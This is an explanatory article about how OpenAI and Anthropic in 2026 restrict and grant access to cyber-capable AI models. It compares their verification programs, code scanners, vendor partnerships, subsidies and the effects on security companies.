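OpenAI's later decisions were much closer to Anthropic's. In August, it delayed a new model, Astra, after safety testing showed critical hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. In OpenAI's safety framework, the "critical" level means that a model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

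OpenAI released Astra in September but kept its strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI then limited GPT-6 Cyber to organizations that already had Red access and passed a separate approval. The company had come to accept that some cyber capabilities were too dangerous for general release.

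### How the two access policies compare

In April, OpenAI objected to any company trying to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria and planned to admit thousands of individual defenders. Anthropic admitted selected organizations to Project Glasswing and gave other companies a scanner that ran on a weaker model.

By December, both companies offered a range of options:

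| User | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary customer | General models with standard safeguards | General models with standard safeguards |
| A verified individual defender | Daybreak Blue, which loosens safeguards on some models but not the newest | Defense Access, which includes Mythos models for defensive work |
| An organization that tests attacks | Daybreak Red, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Red Team Access or Specialized Access |
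| A company that wants its code scanned | Codex Security | Claude Security on the Enterprise plan |

OpenAI used to be more open to individual researchers than Anthropic, but that has partly reversed. An independent researcher can now apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to prompt a Mythos model directly. Individuals can also apply for OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, but it keeps GPT-6.2 Astra's standard safeguards in place, and they can't apply for Red.

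OpenAI's approval process also involves more judgment than its April principles suggested. According to its help page, OpenAI considers the intended use, the risks and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. That last factor could favor a well-known security firm over a small charity that only wants to protect its own website.

Because OpenAI verifies people and lets them prompt the model, a defender can question a finding, test a theory or investigate an attack in progress. A Claude Security customer can discuss a finding with Claude, but can't direct the Mythos model that found it. OpenAI's method can also help someone who has no source code to scan. GPT-5.4-Cyber, for example, could analyze compiled programs for malware.

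An identity check can't predict how someone will use the models. A verified employee could misuse the access, or an attacker could steal the account. OpenAI therefore requires individuals to use a physical security key, a small device that proves the user's identity at login, and monitors how people use the models. These measures make accounts harder to steal and misuse easier to trace, but a determined insider could still do damage before anyone noticed.

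Customers have to do much less to use Anthropic's scanner. Someone at the online shop can scan its code without proving that they are a security professional, but they can't use the scanner as a general tool for attacks. The shop needs an Enterprise plan, and the scanner helps only with problems that a code scan covers.

A fixed scanner's output suits a software team that wants to find flaws in its own code, but a security specialist whose work changes from day to day is better off with direct access. Both companies now seem to accept that neither policy is better for everyone, since each sells a scanner and runs a verification program.

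Cost can also exclude defenders. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. If OpenAI delivers most of it, the subsidy could matter more to a small water utility than the differences between the two companies' verification rules.

### The vendors that work with both companies

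Anthropic named two groups of partners in its April 30 announcement. CrowdStrike, Microsoft Security, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, TrendAI and Wiz were building Opus 4.7 into their security products. Accenture, BCG, Deloitte, Infosys and PwC were helping companies set up security systems that use Claude.

Most of these partners also work with OpenAI. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among the first organizations in Trusted Access for Cyber, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). In June, both joined the Daybreak partner program, along with SentinelOne, TrendAI, Wiz, Accenture and PwC. Of the 11 partners Anthropic named, only Microsoft Security, BCG, Deloitte and Infosys were not on OpenAI's list.

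The partner program lets vendors use GPT-5.5 with loosened safeguards in their own products. Their customers benefit from the model's work, but only the vendors can access it directly. Anthropic later did something similar with Mythos in Claude Security. OpenAI applied the idea to other companies' products sooner, although Mythos Preview was more tightly controlled than GPT-5.5.

Vendors take a risk by helping Anthropic and OpenAI, because both companies sell competing scanners and may learn from their partners which security features customers will pay for. They also set the price of the models. The risk is greatest for companies that sell code scanners themselves, such as Snyk and Semgrep, yet both are OpenAI partners.

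One reason to accept the risk is that code scanning is only part of security. Suppose someone publishes a flaw in a library the online shop uses. Codex Security or Claude Security could help the shop fix its code, but the fix might take days. In the meantime, a network security company could block requests that match the attack, and a monitoring company could check whether anyone had already exploited the flaw. These vendors need access to live systems and experience of real attacks, which a source-code scanner doesn't provide.

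SentinelOne's chief AI officer, Gregor Stewart, wrote that GPT-5.5 helps analysts connect signals from customers' systems and respond to threats. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security and trust officer, wrote that the technology's value "isn't found in the model alone" but also depends on the framework around it. OpenAI selected both statements for its announcement. The vendors also hope the statements are true, because a vendor that added nothing to the model would be easy to replace.

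Because of competition, vendors have little choice but to use the strongest models. If Palo Alto Networks refused, CrowdStrike could still offer them to the same customers. Manoj Nair, Snyk's chief innovation officer, called the company's partnership with OpenAI "a strategic necessity".

Working with two suppliers makes a vendor less dependent on either. In June, a government order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for everyone. A vendor that relied on one of those models would have had a fallback if its product could also run on an OpenAI model. A second supplier also puts the vendor in a better position to negotiate prices.

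Anthropic and OpenAI also benefit from working with security vendors, because many companies already trust a vendor with their networks and would rather add a feature to its product than adopt a new one. Vendors can also watch for misuse among customers they know. OpenAI plans to develop its monitoring and safeguards with its partners.

Vendors with these relationships aren't disinterested when they publish findings about the models, though that doesn't make the findings wrong. Tenable, which considered Mythos Preview too expensive for everyday scanning, is in OpenAI's partner program. Semgrep and Trail of Bits were among the first recipients of a $10 million OpenAI fund for security work.

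### Whether the scanners threaten security companies

When Codex Security launched in March, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases AI Agent Security Tool for Research Preview* (2026) reported that the tool could reduce demand for older security firms' products. Axios' *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* (2026) described growing competition among AI companies and vendors of application security, which protects software itself.

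The threat differs greatly among security vendors. Those that mainly sell code scanning now compete with two AI developers that can include a scanner with a subscription customers already have. The AI developers compete much less with companies that monitor laptops or filter network traffic, and AI-driven attacks could even increase demand for those companies' products.

Spending forecasts suggest the market as a whole is growing. Shao cites a September forecast by the research firm Gartner that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the $25.9 billion of 2025. Older products could still lose business, because customers may pay for AI tools by canceling other products.

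OpenAI clearly wants a larger share of that spending. It released four cyber models in 2026 and hired a chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic, from the security software industry. Google is also competing through its Fairwind Program, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber safeguards, so security vendors now have a third major supplier.
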